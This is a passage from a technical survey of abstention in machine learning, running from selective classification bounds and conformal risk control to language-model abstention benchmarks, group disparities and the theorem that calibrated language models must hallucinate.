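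Yet the problem is easy for a learner that is allowed a few errors. The difficulty of learning an infinite class depends mainly on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For lines in a plane, this is 3. A standard bound quoted by El-Yaniv and Wiener implies that, with 95% probability, any line that fits 10,000 examples has an error rate of at most 0.7%. On the two arcs, the learner can therefore answer everything with an error rate below 1%, but it would have to abstain on every point to guarantee no errors.

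The arcs are an extreme case. If the questions come from a fixed number of overlapping bell-shaped clusters (a mixture of Gaussian distributions), the share of questions the strategy declines shrinks to zero as m grows. In d dimensions and for a fixed δ, that share is at most on the order of (log m)^(d²)/m. The exponent d² grows so fast that the bound is useful in practice only when d is small.

### Limits between zero error and full coverage

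El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied the risk-coverage curve between these two extremes. To show what a learner can achieve, they modified the agreement strategy so that it also answers each disputed question with a fixed probability α. With α = 0 it never errs, and with α = 1 it answers everything. For a finite class, its selective risk at coverage Φ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

[(1 − Φ₀/Φ)/(1 − Φ₀)] × (ln|F| + ln(2/δ))/m,

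where Φ₀ is the coverage guaranteed with zero error, calculated with δ/2 in place of δ. For 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this limit rises in almost a straight line from zero at 99.27% coverage to 0.083% at full coverage.

They also proved a limit that no learner can beat. For any class there is a distribution such that, with probability at least δ, every selective classifier has a selective risk of at least the smaller of

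1/2 − 1/(4Φ) and 1/2 − 1/(2Φ) + v/Φ,

where v = [VC dimension − (16/3) ln(1/(1 − 2δ))]/(16m). With a large sample and high coverage, the second expression is the smaller one. Multiplying it by Φ gives the overall error rate, which is at least v − (1 − Φ)/2. So the error floor under forced answering is v, and each declined question lowers the expected number of errors by at most one half. The proof explains the one half. It uses questions that are missing from the sample and on which the class allows either label, so the learner can do no better than flip a coin.

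The true worst case lies somewhere between the two limits, which are far apart. A class of 100 hypotheses has a VC dimension of at most 6, because labeling seven points in every possible way takes 128 hypotheses. With the same numbers as before, the floor v is then about 0.003%, compared with the achievable 0.083%. The floor reaches zero at 99.993% coverage.

All these results require that F contains the true rule. Suppose a cutoff gives the right answer everywhere except on a stretch of length 0.001 somewhere above it, where the right answer is "no". A sample of 99 random examples misses this stretch about 91% of the time. The remaining cutoffs then usually all agree on "yes" there, so the strategy gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

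### Noisy answers

Random errors in the labels create a similar problem. The true rule may no longer fit all the examples, and sometimes no hypothesis does. In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), El-Yaniv and Wiener replaced the goal of zero error with the goal of only doing as well as h*, the hypothesis in the class with the lowest error rate, on the questions the learner answers. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is h*.

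Their strategy first finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample. It then collects all hypotheses whose error rate on the sample is within a margin of that minimum, which shrinks roughly as 1/√m, and answers only where they all agree. With high probability h* is in this collection, so wherever the learner answers, it agrees with h*.

The coverage guarantee needs two further assumptions. One is that any hypothesis with nearly the lowest error rate also gives nearly the same answers as h*: if its error rate is higher by r, it may differ from h* on at most a share Br^β of the questions, for some constants B ≥ 1 and β between 0 and 1. The other limits how quickly disagreement spreads. Taken together, the hypotheses that each differ from h* on at most a share r of the questions may disagree on a total share of at most θr, where θ is a constant called the disagreement coefficient.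 For a class with VC dimension d, coverage is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least 1 − Bθ(4σ)^β, where

σ = 2√(2[d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)]/m).

If 10% of the labels in the example of a cutoff on a line are flipped at random, then d = 1, θ = 2, β = 1 and B = 1.25. With a million examples and δ = 5%, the guaranteed coverage is about 87%. Without noise, about 100 examples give 98% coverage on average. Part of the difference is due to a loose bound, but noise also makes the bound on the share of declined questions shrink more slowly, at about 1/√m instead of 1/m. Declining removes the errors due to ignorance but not those due to ambiguity, so 10% of the answers will still disagree with the noisy labels, just as 10% of h*'s answers do.

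Finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors is often too slow, so El-Yaniv and Wiener tested an approximation. For each question, they forced a linear classifier to give the opposite answer and measured how many more training errors this caused. If the number hardly rose, the training examples gave little evidence for either answer, and the classifier declined that question before others. They compared this with the common method of declining the questions closest to the classifier's boundary, on six medical data sets with 100 training examples each. Their method had lower error on five and was indistinguishable on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, the common method never got below 8% error, however many cases it declined, while the error of their method fell to zero as it declined more.

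### Allowing a few mistakes

When an adversary chooses the questions, a learner that must never make a mistake may have to abstain a very large number of times. Sayedi and colleagues proved that, for a finite class H that contains the true rule, this number falls to at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) if the learner may make k mistakes.

With one permitted mistake, the learner works as follows. For each question, it counts how many of the remaining hypotheses support each answer. If the minority has fewer than √|H| members, the learner gives the majority's answer, and otherwise it declines. Each abstention removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there can be at most √|H| of them before the first mistake. A mistake removes the majority and leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses. From then on, the learner answers only when all of them agree, which adds fewer than √|H| abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H|.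 For a million hypotheses, the general bound gives these numbers:

| Permitted mistakes | Abstentions, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

The last row uses a simpler method, in which the learner always gives the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses give. Each mistake rules out at least half of them, so a learner that starts with a million hypotheses can make at most 19 mistakes before only one is left.

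Permitting a first mistake reduces the number of abstentions far more than permitting any later one. In the class where each hypothesis assigns "yes" to a single question, a learner allowed one mistake never needs to abstain. It answers "no" until it is wrong, and that mistake identifies the correct hypothesis.

Counting hypotheses is impractical for large classes, so Sayedi and colleagues also gave fast methods for particular classes. Suppose the answer is "yes" if at least one relevant switch is on, but the learner doesn't know which of n switches are relevant. When the switches whose relevance is known don't decide the answer, the learner answers "yes" if two or more of the others are on and declines if only one is. A wrong "yes" shows that at least two switches are irrelevant, while an abstention settles whether one switch is relevant. A learner that makes M mistakes therefore declines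 at most n − 2M times. The best learner that must answer every time can make n mistakes, so the option to decline lowers the worst-case penalty whenever an abstention is penalized less than a mistake.

### Faster learning when declining is slightly cheaper than guessing

Abstention can also change how quickly a learner improves with more examples. Suppose the learner has n noisy examples and wants to match the best hypothesis in a class of VC dimension d, with no assumptions about the noise or the true rule. Under forced answering, its error rate exceeds that of the best hypothesis by up to about √(d/n), so halving the excess takes four times as many examples. No method can improve on this rate in general.

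Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, proved that the excess shrinks much faster if each abstention counts as slightly less than half an error. Let an abstention cost 1/2 − p. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner's average cost exceeds the error rate of the best hypothesis by at most a constant times

[d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)]/(np).

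Ignoring the logarithm, halving this excess takes only twice as many examples. The discount p can be small. In their example, p = 0.01, so an abstention has a loss of 0.49, while a coin flip has an average loss of 0.5.

The slow rate arises when two hypotheses do about equally well on the sample but disagree on many questions, because the learner can't tell which is better and choosing the wrong one raises its error rate. On each question where they disagree, exactly one is right, so their average error there is 1/2. If the learner declines those questions and each counts as 1/2 − p of an error, its loss on each is p below that average. Let D be the share of questions on which they disagree. Uncertainty about which hypothesis is better adds at most about √(Dd/n) to the loss, while declining lowers it by about pD. The difference is at most d/(4np) for any D, which explains the faster rate.

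Their learner uses half of the examples to find the hypothesis with the fewest errors and all those that do nearly as well. It pairs the best hypothesis with each of the others, and each pair gives a classifier that declines to answer where the two disagree. The learner then uses the other half of the examples to choose the classifier with the lowest loss.

A small discount improves the rate only when the sample is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d/(np) is smaller than √(d/n) only if n/d exceeds 1/p², which is 10,000 for p = 0.01. At that discount, with a million examples per unit of VC dimension, the excess is 0.01% under the first rate and 0.1% under the second. With smaller samples the learner loses little, because it matches the usual √(d/n) rate up to a logarithm even if it replaces every abstention with a coin flip. The theorem limits the combined penalty for errors and abstentions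 but does not guarantee any particular coverage. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy show that abstentions become rare as the sample grows if near-best hypotheses give nearly the same answers as the best one. El-Yaniv and Wiener made the same kind of assumption for noisy data.

### Questions from a different source

Except in the adversarial settings, these coverage results assume that questions resemble the examples. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the questions to be completely different. It gives the case of a system that learned to detect abnormal lung scans before 2019 and then receives scans of patients with COVID-19.

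The agreement strategy would still make no errors if the true rule is in the class and doesn't change. But it might never answer. Suppose the rule is "yes" inside some unknown interval of the line and "no" outside, and all the examples so far are "no". A very short "yes" interval could lie around any new number, so the strategy declines every one. Even when the questions resemble the examples, zero error can be out of reach. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result by Jyrki Kivinen (1990) that learning rectangles reliably takes an exponential number of examples.

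They therefore allowed a small error rate, but an adversary can then find a single question that the classifier gets wrong and ask it repeatedly. To limit these errors, they let the learner see the whole batch of test questions, without answers, before it decides which ones to decline. In the interval example, the learner can decline any stretch that contains more than k test questions but no training examples, and answer "no" elsewhere. A hidden interval can then cause at most k errors.

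Their general algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a hypothesis h that fits the training examples. It looks for another hypothesis c that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test questions. If it finds one, it declines wherever c and h disagree and searches again among the remaining questions. It stops when no such c exists, which happens after at most 1/ε rounds. At that point the overall error rate on the test questions is at most ε, because otherwise the true rule would have qualified as c. Rejectron also never declines a training example, so it rarely declines new questions from the same source.

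Let P be the distribution of the training examples and Q that of the test questions, with n of each. For a class of VC dimension d that contains the true rule, with probability at least 1 − δ, the overall error rate on Q is at most 2ε\* and the share of questions from P that the learner declines is at most ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals, d = 2. With a million examples, a million test questions and δ = 5%, the learner answers at most 3.1% of the test questions incorrectly and would decline at most 1.5% of questions like those it trained on. A related theorem covers an adversary who inspects h before choosing the test questions.

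The share of test questions that the learner declines has no such limit, and the learner may decline all of them if they are entirely unlike the examples. The share declined on Q is at most the share declined on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that declining can itself be unfair, for example when a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces declines mainly dark-skinned ones. They recommend collecting more varied training data in such cases.

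They also proved that, for some classes, the sum of the error rate on Q and the declined share of P can't shrink faster than √(d/n). When P and Q are the same, the error rate under forced answering falls at about d/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a target of 1% therefore requires about 10,000 examples per unit of VC dimension with protection against arbitrary questions, instead of 100. If the best hypothesis in the class has an error rate of up to η on both distributions instead of zero, no learner can guarantee a sum below the order of √η, so an η of 0.01% puts the limit on the order of 1%.

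## 2017–2026: coverage and error in trained neural networks

The agreement strategy answers only where all rules that fit the examples agree, which makes it useless for a large neural network. Such a network has millions of adjustable numbers, and for almost any new question, some settings that fit every training example would give different answers. The strategy would therefore decline nearly every question.

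Engineers therefore start from a single trained network and score each of its answers. The score should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. They then sort some held-out questions, which the network did not train on and whose right answers they know, by the scores of the network's answers. They choose a cutoff, and the network declines whenever its answer scores below it.

The last layer of an image classifier outputs one positive number for each class, and these numbers add up to 1. The network answers with the class that has the largest number, and that number is usually the score. It resembles the probability m in Chow's rule, but it is only the network's estimate and is often too high.

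### A chosen error rate for image classifiers

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure for choosing the cutoff. The user supplies a trained classifier, a score, m held-out images with their labels, a target selective risk, and a small allowed probability δ that the guarantee fails.

The procedure sorts the images by score and tries a cutoff in the middle. Suppose n images score above it and the classifier gets w of them wrong. The procedure then calculates the highest true error rate b that is still compatible with so few errors, by solving

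P(at most w errors in n answers, if each is wrong with probability b) = δ/k.

If the bound b is below the target, the search tries a lower cutoff to answer more images. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range, so the search takes k steps, where k is log₂ m rounded up. Each bound is allowed a failure probability of δ/k, so the chance that any of the k bounds fails is at most δ.

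Lower error targets require larger samples. With 25,000 images, k is 15. For a 2% target and δ = 0.1%, at least 476 images must score above the cutoff, even if the classifier gets all of them right, because 0.98ⁿ falls below 0.001/15 only when n reaches 476.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the procedure with ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They set the cutoffs on about 25,000 images and tested them on about 25,000 others. In the "top-1" task the network's best answer must be right, and in the easier "top-5" task the right class must be among its five best answers.

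| Target selective risk | Top-1 coverage | Top-1 test error | Top-5 coverage | Top-5 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 59.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% | 88.5% | 4.6% |

They emphasized a top-5 error of 2%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage. That guarantee seems slightly too strong. At the chosen cutoff, the network answered about 14,800 of the images used to set that cutoff and got 1.81% of them wrong. With those figures, the formula above gives a bound of about 2.3% instead of the reported 2.0%. Still, in all 38 settings they report, on three data sets, the error on the test images stayed below the reported bound.

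Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) also note, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, that the halving search works reliably only if a stricter cutoff always lowers the selective risk. But it can raise the risk by removing right answers and leaving the wrong ones, so the search may fail to find a cutoff that meets the target.

The choice of score made a large difference to how much coverage had to be given up to reach a given error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a score based on how much the network's output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. At 60% coverage on the top-1 task, the error was more than 20% with this score and 10% with the largest output as the score. The classifier's answers were the same in both cases, and only the scores' ranking of them differed.

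### The oracle curve

The best possible ranking puts every right answer above every wrong one. If a network is right on a share a of all questions, this ranking gives a selective risk of zero up to a coverage of a. At any higher coverage c, the risk is 1 − a/c, because the extra answers are all wrong. A network with 75% accuracy could answer 75% of questions without error, or 90% of them with a risk of 16.7%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied why real networks fall short of this ideal risk–coverage curve, called the oracle curve.

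Often no abstention rule can reach the oracle curve. In the earlier example of evenly spread confidence, forced accuracy was also 75%. Chow's rule is optimal there, but its selective risk at 75% coverage is still 18.75% because the evidence leaves many questions ambiguous.

Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a network's curve and the oracle curve into five parts:

- Bayes noise, from questions that remain ambiguous given the evidence.
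- Approximation error, when the network's answers are worse than the best ones the evidence allows.
- Ranking error, the accuracy lost because the score puts the wrong questions above the cutoff.
- Statistical noise, from measuring on a limited number of test questions.
- A remainder from imperfect training and from test questions that differ from the training examples.

They present the sum of these parts as an upper limit on the gap, but the formula as printed can fail. Suppose the right answer is "yes" 40% of the time whatever the evidence, and a model always answers "yes". Its accuracy is 40%, so the oracle curve has no errors up to 40% coverage, while the model errs on 60% of its answers at any coverage. The gap up to 40% coverage is therefore 60 percentage points. The formula gives 40 points for Bayes noise and nothing for approximation or ranking, so it misses the 20 points that the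 model loses by not answering "no". The list of parts is still a useful guide to what can go wrong.

The experiments changed one source of error at a time. On artificial data, adding noise lowered the curve and using a more flexible model raised it. On photographs of 100 kinds of object and of many car models, larger networks came closer to the oracle than a small one did.

A smaller set of tests used two versions of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, on multiple-choice exam questions. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy on the MMLU exam from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the gap, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 10.7 to 8.2 percentage points. For the smaller model, the average gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 points on the noisiest. However, Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how well people and language models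 agreed on the answers, so the noisiest quarter probably includes both ambiguous questions and clear ones that the models could not answer.

### Why recalibration leaves the curve unchanged

Engineers often correct overconfident scores by recalibrating them. Scores are calibrated if answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Suppose a network gets seven of ten answers right, but its scores average 0.85. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Replacing each score s with 2s − 1 lowers the average to 0.70, which matches the accuracy.

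| Answers given | Lowest score accepted | Same score, recalibrated | Is this answer right? | Selective risk | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | yes | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | no | 33.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | yes | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.72 | yes | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.64 | no | 28.6% | 0% |
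| 8 | 0.77 | 0.54 | yes | 25% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.40 | no | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.22 | yes | 30% | 30% |

The recalibrated scores rank the ten answers in the same order. If the network may give six answers, it gives the same six as before, and one of them is still wrong. It also gives the same answers as before at every other level of coverage, so the column of selective risks, which the risk-coverage curve plots, doesn't change. This holds for any recalibration that preserves the order.

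Recalibration changes which point on the curve a fixed cutoff selects. With a cutoff of 0.85, the network gives six answers before recalibration and four afterwards. This helps a user who chooses the cutoff by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against that of an abstention, but not one who sets a minimum coverage.

A new score can improve the curve only if it changes the order of the answers. If it ranked the third answer last, the network could give five answers without any error instead of two.

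The most common recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into numbers that add up to 1. This preserves the order of the questions when there are two classes, but with three or more it can, in rare cases, swap two questions, because the score also depends on how the losing classes compare. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one question scores 0.576 and another 0.512 before scaling, but afterwards the first scores 0.411 and the second 0.428. On the 100-class photographs, temperature scaling made the scores much better calibrated but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because their disagreements add information about which answers are doubtful. Averaging five fine-tuned copies of the smaller Gemma model also helped, while temperature scaling again did not.

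Some designs build the decision to decline into training, for example by giving the network an extra "abstain" output. *Towards Better Selective Classification* attributes their good results mainly to a classifier that generalizes better. It worked better to decide when to decline from that classifier's ordinary class scores than from the extra output.

### Conformal abstention for language models

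An image classifier chooses from a fixed list, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. The probability it assigns to a particular wording also falls as the text gets longer, so this probability is a poor score for long answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead scored each response by agreement. They took one response from Gemini Pro, a Google model, generated ten more with some randomness, and had the same model judge how many of the ten meant the same as the original. This method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

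To set the cutoff they used conformal risk control, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how good the score is. It needs a calibration set of n questions with known answers. The rule picks the lowest cutoff for which

(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error rate the user accepts. With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the model may give at most nine wrong answers on the calibration set. With α = 5%, the set must contain at least 19 questions, because otherwise even zero errors are too many and the model has to decline everything.

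The added 1 counts the new question as a possible error. If its right answer were also known, one could choose the lowest cutoff that leaves at most ten wrong answers among all 100 questions. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance that it is answered wrongly at that cutoff is at most 10%. The actual rule allows only nine errors among the other 99, so its cutoff is at least as high. Raising the cutoff never adds a wrong answer, so the 10% limit holds for the actual rule too.

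This last step works for the overall error rate but not for the selective risk, which can rise with the cutoff. The guarantee therefore covers wrong answers as a share of all questions. A model that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong satisfies a 10% limit. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can produce a cutoff that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested stricter rules that hold with 95% probability for the particular calibration set. With enough calibration questions, the best of these rules performed much like the simpler one.

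They tried the method on 4,000 reasoning questions about when a person could have visited a place, which often produced long responses. They used 3,200 of the questions for calibration and set a 10% limit on error. Even with the simplest cutoff, the lowest one that met the limit on the calibration set, the model declined 11.7% of the test questions when it used a version of the agreement score and 22.8% when it used the probability of the response. The overall error was almost the same, at about 8%. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

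The researchers calculated that the true error rate on the reasoning questions could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured rate. The model itself graded whether each response matched the right answer, and it made four mistakes in a hand-checked sample of 100.

#### Limits on the share of wrong answers

Several 2026 papers try to control the selective risk instead. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a cutoff that meets the target on the calibration set is not guaranteed to meet it on new questions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) picks the lowest cutoff that meets the target and derives a guarantee from how stable this choice is when the calibration data change slightly.

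*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses a more cautious rule, which requires the chosen cutoff and every stricter one to meet the target. In the table of ten answers, a 20% target would allow six answers under the lowest-cutoff rule but only two under this one, because the error rate exceeds 20% when three or four answers are given. Even so, the guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set and, according to the paper, should not be presented as a guarantee for a finite one.

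A guarantee also doesn't imply a low error rate. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) derives finite-sample bounds on how often the model answers and how often its answers are right. Its method beat the alternatives on six data sets, but on average only 75.0% of its answers were correct.

#### When the questions change

The argument with 100 questions assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning the new one could just as well have been any of the others. This assumption fails if an operator calibrates a model on trivia and its users then ask about medicine. The cutoff might still work, but the proof no longer guarantees anything about the error rate.

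Rabanser and Papernot measured the effect of such changes on image classifiers. They corrupted photographs with noise, blur or artificial fog, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital system whose data had not been used to train it. In both cases the risk-coverage curve moved further from the oracle, and for the photographs the gap grew as the corruption became more severe. High scores had become less reliable, so declining to classify low-scoring images removed fewer of the errors.

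### Whether language models decline when they should

Some tests include questions that have no answer or that leave out necessary information, so that declining is the only correct response. The main result of one such benchmark, *AbstentionBench* (2025), is given in its subtitle: "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions". Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Summarizing the large evaluations to date, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that even leading models fail to decline reliably when a question concerns the unknown future, rests on a false premise or lacks context, and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably helps.

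Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause inside ten smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets. The unanswerable questions in one set had no known answer, those in another came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and those in the third lacked a document needed for one step of the reasoning. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

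On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. But in pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more strongly toward answering the answerable one about 81% of the time.

The researchers then identified the parts of each network that most affected this preference, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers shifted the preference toward answering, and later ones shifted it back, often too weakly. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and it wrongly declined 2.5 times less often. The networks therefore contained information that their final score left out. Training the classifier to extract it required questions labeled as answerable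 or unanswerable, but the classifier also improved decisions on benchmarks it had not been trained on.

#### Self-questioning

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a method that needs only prompts. The model lists the facts it would need to answer a question, rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a cutoff. Şenol ran the method on eleven models with the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and compared it with requiring the same models to reason step by step and then choose an option.

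With a cutoff of 0.9, coverage was 87.6%, the overall error rate fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and the selective risk fell from 13.1% to 10.3%. Both rates fell for all eleven models. Lower cutoffs gave little control over coverage, which fell only from 94.5% to 93.7% when the cutoff was raised from 0.5 to 0.8, because most confidence ratings were close to 1.

Declining the same share of questions at random would have cut the overall error rate to 11.5% and left the selective risk at 13.1%. A perfect ranking, shown by the oracle curve, would have cut the overall error rate to about 0.7%. Self-questioning achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over random declining.

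Abstaining also lost many correct answers, because each model declined about 100 questions on average and had answered about 69% of them correctly when forced. By Chow's arithmetic, declining these questions is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 3.2 times as harmful as an unanswered question. The method also needs three prompts per question instead of one.

TruthfulQA may be a weak test of differences between models. Eight of the eleven models scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when they answered directly, even though they range from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5. Şenol also tested five of the models on 300 ordinary factual questions with open answers. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions when the models answered only 83.0% of them, so a third of the answers given were still wrong.

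### Unequal effects across groups

A cutoff that lowers the error rate on average can raise it for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective classification can magnify disparities across groups*, found that declining can widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups. In an invented example of how this happens, a classifier handles 100 cases from each of two groups, and many of its errors in group B have high scores, perhaps because it relies on a clue that is misleading for that group.

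| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong, answering everything | 90 and 10 | 80 and 20 | 170 and 30 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Right and wrong, with a cutoff | 78 and 2 | 38 and 12 | 116 and 14 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 97.5% | 76% | 89.2% |

The cutoff raises overall accuracy from 85% to 89.2%, but the gap between the groups grows from 10 to 21.5 points. Group B gets fewer answers, and those answers are less likely to be right than before. Its error rate across all cases, including declined ones, still falls from 20% to 12%, so a report that gives only this rate would show an improvement for both groups.

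One remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each group, much as Fumera and colleagues used a separate threshold for each class. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets cutoffs for groups and for subgroups within them, and limits the error in each. Its strongest guarantee requires separate calibration questions for every level of the hierarchy, which leaves fewer for each cutoff. Its experiments reuse the same questions across levels, which weakens the guarantee by a small measured amount. In tests with three models, changing one calibration question altered the chosen cutoff in fewer than 6% of cases and reversed under 0.5% of the decisions on average.

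Separate cutoffs can equalize error rates, but they don't change the order of the answers within a group. If a group's errors have the highest scores, a strict limit on error may leave that group with almost no answers, and only a better scoring method or classifier would help. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the parts of the gap separately for each group and documenting what happens to the cases a system declines. They also warn that an institution could use a model's uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people it doesn't want to serve.

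## 2023–2026: the error floor of a model that matches its training text

In the tests described so far, the model answers a question or declines. A base model, which has only learned to imitate text, can also write without a question. Kalai and Vempala proved a minimum error rate for this case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. If the model's output matches its training text closely enough, at least a predictable share of what it writes is false, even if all the training text was true.

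Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Treating such a sentence as likely is useful for a phone keyboard, which should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a program that generates such sentences will nearly always produce false ones, because no rule connects a person to a particular lunch. They call such facts arbitrary, meaning a model that hasn't read them can't work them out from other facts. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn from other examples.

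The setting deliberately favors the model. The training text consists of n independent documents from an unchanging source. Each document states at most one arbitrary fact, and all the stated facts are true. The model then writes documents without a prompt.

### Turing's estimate of the missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source states a fact that none of the n training documents contained. It depends on unseen facts, but it can be estimated by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the sample by the number of documents. The result is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the "monofact" estimate. The method is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

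Suppose ten posts report lunches. Four mention Ana's soup, three mention Ben's curry, and the other three each mention a lunch that no other post does. The singleton rate is 3/10, so about 30% of future posts should report a lunch that isn't in the sample. This works because any of the ten posts could equally well have arrived last, and three of them would have reported a new lunch if they had.

Ten posts are too few for a reliable estimate, but the estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n posts, regardless of how common each fact is. For example, with 1,000 equally common facts and 1,000 posts, the singleton rate and the missing mass both average 36.8%.

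### Calibration for a model that writes

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match its accuracy. Kalai and Vempala instead compare how often the model produces a statement with how often the source does, counting different wordings of one fact as the same statement. By their definition, a model is calibrated if, for every z, the statements it produces with probability z have an average probability of z in the source.

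Suppose a source states fact A in 50% of its documents, B in 30%, and C and D in 10% each, and never states any of eight plausible falsehoods. A model that has seen only A and B produces each of them with probability 40% and each of the other ten statements with probability 2%. This model is calibrated because the source's average is also 40% across A and B and 2% across the other ten. It hallucinates 16% of the time because it produces each of the eight falsehoods with probability 2%.

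Miscalibration is the largest difference, over all sets of statements, between the total probability the model gives a set and the total the source would give it if each statement had the average probability for its group. If the model stopped producing the ten rare statements and wrote A and B half the time each, it would never hallucinate, but its miscalibration would rise from 0 to 20%. Its miscalibration would also rise to 20% if it kept A and B at 40% each and wrote "I don't know" in the remaining 20% of documents.

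Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. A model that produces every plausible statement equally often also meets it, even though nearly all of its statements are false.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The hallucination rate is an overall error rate, the share of all the model's documents that contain a false statement. The number s describes how rare true statements are, with at most e^(−s) facts for every falsehood. The last term allows for sampling error in the singleton rate.

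The theorem also needs a regularity assumption. Given the training text, all unseen statements must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. A looser version allows these values to be up to r times the average for some unseen statements, and multiplies the third term by r.

In a hypothetical example from Kalai and Vempala, half of all posts about lunches state a fact that appears only once. With a million posts, a million falsehoods for every fact, and δ = 1%, the last two terms of the bound are 0.03% and 0.62%, so a calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 49.3% of the posts it writes. For a model with 20% miscalibration, the floor is 29.3%.

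The proof starts with the source, which gives the unseen facts a total probability equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model's probabilities are the source's probabilities averaged within groups of statements. Averaging can shift probability from unseen facts to seen ones, but only within a group that contains both. Because there are many more unseen statements than seen facts, the expected shift is tiny. A calibrated model therefore gives the unseen statements nearly all of the missing mass, and miscalibration can lower that total by at most the amount of the miscalibration.

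The model also cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, because each has the same chance of being true, at most e^(−s). However the model divides its probability among these statements, the expected share on true ones is at most e^(−s), and the rest is hallucination. These results hold on average. A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ has δ in the denominator of the third term.

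No proof could raise this floor much in general, because an almost calibrated program can have a hallucination rate that never exceeds the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala describe one that repeats a random training fact most of the time and, with a probability equal to the singleton rate, makes a random claim that was not in its training data.

### What forces the false statements

Calibration to the training text forces the model to make factual claims. The model isn't asked questions, so it can't decline one, but it could still write something that makes no claim. Kalai and Vempala allow for documents that state no arbitrary fact, which never count as hallucinations, but a calibrated model writes them only about as often as they appear in the training text. The same limit applies to explicit abstentions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that a model is unlikely to stop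 partway and admit that it has no idea if its training data contains no such retractions.

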